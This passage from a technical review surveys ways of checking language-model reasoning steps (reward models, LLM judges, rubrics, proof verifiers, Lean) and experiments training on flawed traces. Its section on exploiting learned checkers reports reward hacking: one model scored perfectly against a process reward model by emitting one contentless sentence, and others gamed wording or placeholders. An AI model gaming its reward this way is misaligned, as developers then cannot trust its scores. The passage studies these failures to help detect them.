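Most of the methods so far don't grade the steps they train on. Uesato and colleagues were the first to directly compare feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

One model learned from its own traces, much as in STaR, starting with five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned from GSM8K's human solutions through SFT. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and its most common answer was taken as final. Accuracy was similar, with 23.5% of answers wrong after training on self-generated traces and 22.3% after training on human solutions. Human raters then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. The trace error rate was 19.8% for the self-trained model and 11.4% for the one trained on human solutions.

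In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day, and the model has to calculate how many he uses in two days. It multiplies 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but its solution includes the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day."

The raters often disagreed, so neither model's trace error rate is precise, but the model trained on its own traces did worse under both ways of counting errors. If a step counts as wrong only when two raters marked it, that model's rate is 7.9% and the other's is 4.8%. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

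The answer check may not have caused the difference. When the researchers further trained the model that had learned from human solutions on its own correct-answer traces, its trace error rate went from 11.4% to 12.1%, well within the noise. The other model started with only five examples to imitate, so its traces were probably worse from the beginning, and the answer check did not remove them.

### Reward models trained on answers and on steps

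Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models, which are language models that output a score after each step. For the process reward model, raters marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The outcome reward model needed no raters because each step's label was whether the solution ended in the right answer.

The researchers used these models to choose among the 96 solutions at test time, and in some runs also to select traces for further training:

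| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace error rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own traces, answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Own traces, answer check | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
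| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

For the model trained on human solutions, most of the fall in trace errors came from choosing a better solution at test time. Training against the outcome reward model then lowered the rate from 4.4% to 3.4%, a change much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The lowest error rates, 12.7% for final answers and 3.4% for traces, both came from using this reward model, which was trained without step labels.

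Although the reward model's training labels came only from final answers, its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. For example, the outcome labels mark both steps as wrong in the failed solution "3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 16" to the baker problem. But the reward model cannot predict from "3 × 8 = 24" alone that a mistake will follow, and the same step appears in many solutions that reach the correct answer, 14, so it learns to give the step a high score. Uesato and colleagues add that recognising a correct step is probably easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that the agreement with step labels may not hold outside mathematics. It depends on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers (a low β).

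### What process reward models catch

Human step labels are expensive. PRM800K, a public dataset for training process reward models, took about 800,000 of them (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026, *LeanPRM*). Researchers usually label steps by sampling continuations from each step instead, as Setlur and colleagues did.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, show how noisy step labels are when they are estimated from sampled continuations. If a model succeeds about half the time from each of two neighbouring points in a trace, then with *n* continuations from each point, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*), or 0.18 when *n* is 16. In one trace they measured closely, the average change from one step to the next was only about 0.05, and detecting that reliably takes around 1,600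 continuations from each point. The chance of success in this trace fell from 89% to 19% overall, but no single step showed a statistically clear drop. They therefore label the first step at which the chance of success has fallen clearly below its starting level. This label still reflects how likely the model is to reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid.

Process reward models also seem weak at the task that matters most here, spotting flawed solutions with correct answers. Mang and colleagues compared three detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the flawed solutions and raises few false alarms. An open process reward model scored 0.38, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model given a list of common flaws scored 0.55, and their own rubric-based method scored 0.69.

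Process reward models also don't help much in choosing among solutions from current reasoning models. When Xiong and colleagues used one to pick from eight solutions by Qwen3-14B, accuracy on competition problems was 54.6%, compared with 54.5% for a single attempt and 62.4% for a majority vote.

A weak check can still improve training data if developers use it cautiously. Ye and colleagues built PROF, a filter that works alongside GRPO. It samples more solutions than training needs and separates them by whether the final answer is right. Among those with right answers, it keeps the ones whose steps a process reward model scores highest on average. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

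On samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, discarding the lower-ranked half of the correct-answer solutions removed 66% of those that Claude had judged flawed. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The filter lowers the share of flawed solutions among those with correct answers from 26% to 18%, but it also discards 44% of the sound ones. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct answers with PROF and 8% with GRPO alone. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 51.7% with PROF and 49.9% without. These gains are small, but they require no new step labels.

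### Judges and rubrics

A strong general-purpose model can check a whole solution for errors without special training. The formula for the answer check also applies to this kind of judge, if α is now the chance that a sound solution passes and β the chance that a flawed one does. In Mang and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83% of the solutions that human annotators called sound and 3% of those they called flawed. A filter with those rates would multiply the odds of sound reasoning by about 28, compared with 4.5 for the answer check in the earlier example of a five-option question.

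Judges do worse on harder material. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, decide whether Olympiad proofs were fully correct. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, was 81% to 85%.

Strong judges are also expensive to run throughout reinforcement learning. Mang and colleagues therefore used Gemini to write a rubric for each problem, listing what any sound solution must establish. For a problem where models tend to generalise from a few cases, the rubric would require an argument that covers all of them. Gemini then graded sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the grades on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers estimate that writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem, while scoring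 every step of ten solutions would take about 200.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with these scores as the reward and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This metric counts a problem only if Gemini accepts the reasoning behind at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from 58% to 84%.

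With so many attempts, Gemini has many chances to miss a flaw. If it accepts 3% of flawed solutions and a model writes 20 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem, there is a 46% chance that it accepts at least one, assuming independent errors. Missed flaws help a model more if it finds more right answers. This problem affects the counts of individual flaws less. Miracle steps, where the correct value appears without a derivation, fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

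Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training examples and judged the results, so any bias in it could have inflated the gain. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human annotators and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They could not tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from having Gemini as a teacher. Of the solutions that the small model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still flawed.

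### Verifiers for written proofs

A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a reference, so training on proofs requires checking the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The training data were proofs that mathematicians had scored, and the verifier's reward was higher the closer its score came to theirs.

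A verifier could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score and citing faults that don't exist. So the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality rating the meta-verifier gave the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then used the verifier to train a model that writes a proof and assesses it. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the model's score for its own proof and *m* the quality of its self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

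$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

A model receives a reward of 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose flaws it describes accurately, and 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. Its reward therefore increases if it finds its own errors, and increases more if it fixes them before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. With extensive search at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam,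 an undergraduate competition. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted the method to NVIDIA's Nemotron models but dropped the reward for self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the threshold for gold. During its search, two versions of the model each judge a proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if all 16 judgments give full marks. The researchers tested this rule and two looser ones on 300 proofs, treating a proof as correct if a jury of three other companies' models gave it full marks:

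| Judgments that must give full marks | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | Odds of a correct proof multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |
| At least 14 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 2.4 |
| At least 12 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 2.7 |

Requiring unanimity discards four in five correct proofs. That is acceptable for collecting training data if sampling new proofs takes little compute, though the proofs that pass may be mostly the easy ones. The estimate of 17 is rough because it depends on only two incorrect proofs that passed.

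Asking the model more often doesn't always expose a wrong proof. One of those two proofs received full marks in all 24 judgments from three versions of the model, although there is a counterexample to its conclusion. Using a different company's model doesn't always help either. At the 2026 IMO, the system's verifier and the outside jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, which was higher than the official score. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The competition run, including the search for proofs, took about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems.

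### Checks that a program can run

A program can check steps without a learned judge if the steps are in a form it can read. The crudest approach is to compare a model's intermediate results with those in a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with the share of matching steps as its reward. It solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% after training on final answers. The paper's abstract also reports more valid steps, but in its measurements on 45 questions, only 22% of traces were valid after training on matching steps, compared with 40% after training on answers. The model trained on matching steps wrote long traces that repeated and contradicted themselves, and the reward checked only the numbers in them. When the reward was nine parts step matching and one part answer check,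 60% of traces were valid. With so few questions, these differences in validity are suggestive at best.

Logic engines check the inference itself. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogicGuide, a tool built on a theorem-proving program. The model first translates a problem's premises into formal statements. Each time the model is about to draw a conclusion, the program lists everything that follows in one step, and the model must choose from that list. From "every wumpus is feisty" and "Sam is a wumpus", it can conclude that Sam is feisty but not that Sam is friendly.

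They tested LogicGuide on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, where a guess passes the answer check half the time. Two rounds of ordinary STaR did not meaningfully improve LLaMA 13B. When the model used LogicGuide and trained on every solution with the right answer, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round, but some of those solutions still ended in a guess. Training only on solutions that LogicGuide had certified all the way to the answer raised accuracy to 86%. This is one of the clearest cases in which filtering by validity improved accuracy more than filtering by the answer alone.

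LogicGuide guarantees that conclusions follow from the formal premises, but not that the premises match the original text. Mistranslations usually left the model unable to reach any conclusion, and it formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions. Poesia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own solutions to such puzzles and tested it, without LogicGuide, on exam questions in ordinary language. It answered 65% correctly after training on solutions written with LogicGuide, 58% after training on those written without it, and 52.5% before fine-tuning.

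Lean, a proof assistant, extends this kind of checking to most of mathematics. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules, so developers can use the result as a reward for models that write formal proofs. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* describes a 2026 example in which a proof that passes earns at least 1, while a well-formatted attempt that fails earns at least 0.1 if it contains no prohibited constructs. The prohibitions are necessary because Lean has placeholders, such as the keyword "sorry", that stand in for a missing proof. A model can also correctly prove the wrong theorem, so developers must check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

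Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. A Claude model wrote each sentence of a proof together with a matching line of Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. The researchers labeled the steps before the first failure as correct, and the failed step and every step after it as incorrect. This produced 152,005 step labels without human annotators.

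Lean's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections. When Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels, it disputed 1 of the 52 that the procedure labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A sound sentence can fail Lean's check because the model misused a Lean command. The researchers removed the failures they could trace to such causes, but Claude still judged 43% of the flagged steps sound among the two most common kinds of mathematical error they kept.

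A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels reached a balanced accuracy of 66% on Olympiad proofs, compared with 57% for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Both were well behind the large commercial models. On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error in a solution, the verifier trained on human labels did better, scoring 83 to the other's 75.

### How a learned checker can be exploited

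The batch determines how often the checker errs when developers use it to filter a fixed set of traces. If they use its score as a reward instead, training makes the traces it overrates more likely, so β can rise until a high score is only weak evidence that a trace is correct.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with a process reward model's score as its only reward. With a reward model from the company Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step. This reward was the lowest score given to any step, so a sentence with no mathematics had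 no wrong step to lower it.

To find out what the Skywork model had been rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest of the gain isn't evidence of sound reasoning either, because so few answers were right. Rephrasing had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, which suggests that the trained model had learned to use unusual wording that the reward model was sensitive to.

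A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such tests usually measure whether a reward model can locate errors or rank good traces above bad ones, not how it behaves when a model optimises traces against it. Simple changes to the input can reveal more. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and kept only the solution, the average score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell by only 0.07.

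The clearest sign of exploitation during training is a rising score while accuracy on problems with known answers stays flat or falls. Growing solution length is another sign. When Ye and colleagues added a process reward model's scores to the answer reward, their model began to write long, repetitive solutions full of easy steps. Its average accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO alone. PROF, which used the same reward model only to choose among solutions, kept length under control.

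Exploitation also depends on how long and how hard developers train against the same checker. Uesato and colleagues' reward models did not collapse, probably because the researchers ran only five rounds of selecting and imitating good samples and kept the round with the most correct answers. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier on proofs from the improving model. Mang and colleagues keep their scorer fixed and warn that it may become less accurate as the model changes. Persuasive wording has no effect on Lean, but a model can still exploit a badly translated statement or a permitted placeholder.

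### Which check suits which task

Comparing a trace's final answer with a reference answer takes little enough compute to be the first check wherever a reference exists. Which further check to use depends mainly on how easily flawed reasoning can reach that answer and whether a program can parse the steps.

| Task | Suitable check | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | Answer check, then a reward model to choose among the correct solutions | Odd or false statements that don't affect the answer |
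| True-or-false or multiple-choice logic with explicit premises | Logic engine, keeping only fully certified solutions | Premises translated wrongly |
| Competition problems with short answers | Answer check plus problem-specific rubrics or a strong judge | Flaws that the judge also misses |
| Proofs in ordinary language | Several strong judges and a strict threshold, with experts reading a sample | Blind spots that the judges share |
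| Proofs written in Lean | Lean, with placeholders banned | A formal statement that differs from the problem |
| Arguments that resist formal translation, as in much of law | A strong judge for filtering, not as the sole reward, with experts reading a sample | No independent measure to expose the judge's errors |

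## What happens when models are trained on wrong traces

Checking steps takes money and computing power, so it is worth doing only if training on wrong traces harms models. Several groups have tested this by training models on traces they knew to be wrong. Some of those models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and a few did better. Much depends on what was wrong with the traces, which could range from a slip near the end of a sound solution to a correct solution to a different problem.

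### Solutions that end in the wrong answer

Chandra and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the wrong-answer solutions, which an ordinary filter would have discarded, and for comparison trained separate copies on correct-answer solutions and on human ones. The Gemma model made so few mistakes on GSM8K that only 594 problems had a wrong-answer solution, so the researchers cut the other two sets to 594 as well.

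| Test and model | Human solutions | Wrong-answer solutions | Correct-answer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH500, Gemma 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH500, Gemma 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP (programming), Gemma 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP (programming), Llama 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | – | 16% | 36% |
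| Countdown, Llama 8B | – | 21% | 38% |

Training on wrong-answer solutions beat training on human ones in every comparison, but it matched training on correct-answer solutions only on GSM8K. The gap there is one or two points, and each figure is the model's best test score from any point in training. The two sets may also have covered different problems. The wrong-answer set could include only problems that the large model sometimes failed, so it leans towards harder ones, while the correct-answer solutions were a random sample.

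Human solutions are also a weak baseline on MATH500. Before training, with four worked examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 17% of the problems and the Llama model solved 19%. Training on human solutions changed neither score.

In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on solutions that followed the rules but missed the target did about half as well as models trained on correct solutions. They still scored up to about ten points higher than untrained models given four examples in the prompt, so they learned something even from wrong solutions, perhaps how to lay out an attempt.

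### Familiar wording and valid steps

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for these results, that model-written text is more familiar to a model than human text and that many steps in a wrong-answer solution are valid. They read 20 wrong-answer solutions from two models and found only minor flaws in 13. In the problem about choosing four courses, for instance, one wrong-answer solution took the right approach but made an arithmetic error, while the correct-answer solution counted the same programmes three times. Sorting by final answer may therefore have produced two sets with a similar share of valid steps.

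Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. The researchers had the large Gemma model write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with its solutions that reached the correct answer. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model on each mixture and again used the loss at the start of training to estimate how unfamiliar the text was.

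| Training data | Loss at the start | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17% |
| Correct-answer solutions | 0.57 | 23% |
| Wrong-answer solutions | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

The flawed and correct-answer solutions were almost equally familiar to the model, but it solved 8% of problems after training on only the flawed ones and 23% after training on the correct-answer ones. The content of the solutions must account for most of the difference. Before this training, the model solved 12% without examples in its prompt, so training on only flawed solutions made it worse.

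Familiarity seems to matter more in the comparison with human solutions. The paraphrased human solutions, which had helped the smaller model, raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30% to 37%, the highest with any data the researchers tried. But perplexity, which is lower for text that is more predictable to a model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change to explain a seven-point gain.

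These results suggest that scattered mistakes in the training data harm a model much less than reasoning that is wrong throughout. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which similarly found that many isolated miscalculations did little harm, but even a few errors that spoiled every later step did damage.

Li and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in their paper's title, that "structure, not content, is what matters". According to the summary in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on traces for mathematics and coding problems still improved greatly on its original scores when many of the mathematical operations in the traces were wrong. This shows that training on such traces is better than no training, but not that it is as good as training on correct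 ones. Chandra and colleagues' experiment with completely flawed solutions shows that content can matter a great deal.

### Wrong reasons followed by right answers

Training data can also pair a wrong trace with the right answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) made such data for questions about a supplied text in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. Each trace contains a label for the type of question and a quotation of the fact that answers the question.

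One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace labels the relation "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make an incorrect trace, the researchers chose a wrong label and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. After training on such traces, a small Llama model labelled the relation "overlap", quoted a job at an air force college in 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

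The experiments used three sets of questions. CoTemp QA is about overlapping dates, MARCO consists of real search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions from short texts.

| Test and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
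| MARCO, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

The model did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in four. In five, it did better with no trace than with a correct one. These questions mostly don't need a written trace, which limits the harm a wrong one can do. Training on this data also leads the model to ignore its trace, because the wrong fact is always followed by the right answer, which the model can predict only from the question and the text.

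It is also unclear how wrong the traces were. On MARCO, models trained to quote wrong facts quoted the right one more often than models trained on correct traces (for Qwen, 52.5% against 40.6%). Either the scoring was lenient or many of the supposedly wrong facts were relevant. A statistical test on the models trained with incorrect traces found no significant link between the accuracy of the trace and the accuracy of the answer. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent, but the test result is only weak evidence for that.

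### Search traces in mazes

A program can check traces much more precisely when they follow a known algorithm. *Beyond Semantics* uses A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, on mazes in a 30 × 30 grid. A* keeps a list of cells to explore. It scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken to reach it and the fewest that could remain to the goal, then explores the cell with the lowest total. For example, if the start is at (1, 3), the goal is at (2, 5) and the cell (1, 4) is free, that cell is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so its total is 3.

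The trace has one entry for each cell that A* adds to the list and one for each cell it finishes exploring. A checking program replays these entries and rejects a trace if it enters a wall, explores a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the model's answer.

The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct trace and path. A model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. A model trained on cave-like mazes, which can have loops, found a path through 56.2%, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. In a separate run, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% when the search was as long as those in training to 51.8% when it was somewhat longer.

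Next, the researchers gave each maze the trace from a different maze and kept the correct path. The model trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 83.3% of the mazes without loops, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. On cave-like mazes it solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. A second training run from different random starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%. Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on only one kind, so the researchers concluded that consistency matters more than meaning.

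A model trained on paths without traces solved just 10.0% of the mazes without loops, so training on the swapped traces helped. The traces may have given the model room for extra computation before the answer. The model may also have learned from them which cells are next to each other, since this is true of the grid whichever maze a trace came from. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

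In the paper's appendix, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on mazes without loops. On a different kind of maze, with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after paths alone. On a cave-like kind, the figures were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their main findings, but swapped traces no longer gave any advantage over paths alone, and they did worse than correct traces on both kinds of maze.

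*Beyond Semantics* also tested whether reinforcement learning makes traces more valid. The researchers trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. For mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of correct paths with valid traces rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. For cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but that share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives the percentage of cave-like mazes solved with a valid trace, which fell from 46% to 39%, so the whole gain in accuracy came from correct paths that followed invalid traces.

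The shape of the mazes could explain the difference. A maze without loops has only one route between two cells, so a faulty search will rarely find it. A cave can have many routes, and the researchers accepted any path that reached the goal, not just the shortest. β (the chance that an invalid trace ends in a right answer) is therefore probably higher in caves, so checking answers does less to favour valid traces there. The researchers did not test this explanation.

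### A word problem about manatees

Ye and colleagues created a similar test for word problems, called iGSM, and used it for their experiments with inserted errors. Puduppully and colleagues used it to compare right answers with valid traces. One of its problems, slightly reworded, is:

> Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

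To keep numbers small, iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23. The solution takes five operations:

1. Ilea in each manatee: 18.
2. Manatees in each salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands in each manatee: 21.
4. Organs in each manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 16.
5. Organs in each salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves a remainder of 14.

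The answer is 14, and the walruses are irrelevant. The problem never mentions the total in step 4, so the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are both organs and add them up.

A program accepts a trace as valid if it passes four checks:

1. The trace defines every quantity before using it.
2. It calculates each quantity from exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
3. Its arithmetic is right modulo 23.
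4. It ends with the quantity in the question.

If step 4 added the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea, the result would still be 16 because both numbers are 21, but the trace would fail the second check. However, the checks don't test how a step combines its inputs. One model had to multiply the number of each animal by the number of bones in that animal. It multiplied the lizards by the bones of a crocodile and the crocodiles by the bones of a lizard, and its trace passed all four checks with a wrong answer.

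### Why right answers survive invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model only on valid traces of up to 15 operations and tested it on 4,096 problems at each length. Their counts are enough to calculate β and also α, which is the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer.

| Operations | Valid traces | α | β | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 41% | 0.5% |
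| 20 | 80.2% | 96.0% | 32% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 42.4% | 93.7% | 32% | 31.6% |

The 41% figure comes from only 49 invalid traces. Between 20 and 23 operations, β hardly changed. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose because the model wrote far fewer valid traces, not because invalid traces became more likely to reach the right answer.

On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had an invalid trace. In 352 of these, the program could not parse the trace, often because of a small slip such as writing a capital *U* for a quantity that the trace had named *u*. None had an arithmetic error. Another 377 looked fine but used the wrong input in some step. In 234 of those, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or led to the same result, as in the example with 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, which erased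 the error.

Such coincidences are common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. In ordinary arithmetic, a wrong input would usually change the answer, so β would probably be lower.

The 31.6% figure also depends on how well the model learned the task. Ye and colleagues reported that their model solved 76.8% of the 23-operation problems with a valid trace, while Puduppully and colleagues' version, trained with the same recipe, solved 39.7%. If α and β were the same for the better model, about 7% of its correct answers would have an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues got figures close to 31.6% in a second run and in another with twice as much training, so the result is stable for models of this quality.

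### Scrambled traces and traces from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues then scrambled the tokens in the first 10% of each training trace's sentences. None of the traces produced by the model trained on this data passed the checks, but its accuracy was 98.5% at 15 operations and 60.1% at 23, compared with 98.8% and 58.0% for the model trained on intact traces.

This is less surprising given that most of each trace was an ordinary solution. The researchers always scrambled whole sentences, so the scrambled part covered about a fifth of the tokens, and it still contained the right names and numbers. The model had to recover a few early values from that part and could then continue as usual, while the program rejected the whole trace because it could not parse the beginning.

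Heavier damage to the traces did lower accuracy. A model trained on traces with half the sentences scrambled solved 42.9% of problems with 15 operations. With all the sentences scrambled, accuracy fell to 4.8%, below the 24.7% for a model trained to answer without any trace.

The model trained on traces swapped between problems wrote traces completely unrelated to the problem it was given. In one test problem, each bass has 11 bones of a certain kind, each shark has as many of another kind, and the question is how many bones a shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all with the value 0, and answered 11. On the next example, it wrote almost the same lines and correctly answered 7.

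That model solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, but the model trained with no trace solved 88%, so the 82% is not evidence that irrelevant traces help. Both were nearly perfect on problems with up to four operations, which are common in the test set and evidently short enough to solve without written steps. On problems of 20 or more operations, both did little better than a model that always answers 0.

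The maze experiments included the same three kinds of training:

| Task and model | Answers only | Swapped traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, trained from scratch | 10.0% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| Long-corridor mazes, Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 76.6% | 99.3% |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| iGSM, exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 19.9% | 98.8% |

Only the maze model trained from scratch did better with swapped traces than without traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes and word problems differ because unfamiliar mazes change the layout of the grid but not its size, whereas longer word problems need more calculations that depend on one another, and a model can do only so many of those before it has to write something down.

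### Whether the models plan their solutions

Ye and colleagues had concluded, much more positively, that models trained on iGSM learn to reason and plan. Their models solved problems longer than any in training. The harder version of the benchmark has at least 90 trillion solution patterns, even ignoring names and numbers, so a small model could not have memorised them. The models also left out irrelevant quantities such as the walruses. Ye and colleagues argue that to do this, a model must work out before it starts to write which quantities it needs.

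Ye and colleagues looked for this plan with a small classifier like the one in their experiments with inserted errors. From the model's internal state at the end of the question, the classifier predicted whether each quantity was needed, with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. It did much worse on a model with random parameters, so the information came from what the trained model had learned. Other classifiers identified which quantities depended on which, including quantities that no solution needed. Ye and colleagues see this as a skill that the training data did not require.

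Puduppully and colleagues reply that short solutions are weak evidence of planning, because the training solutions were all as short as possible. When they trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on the shortest solutions.

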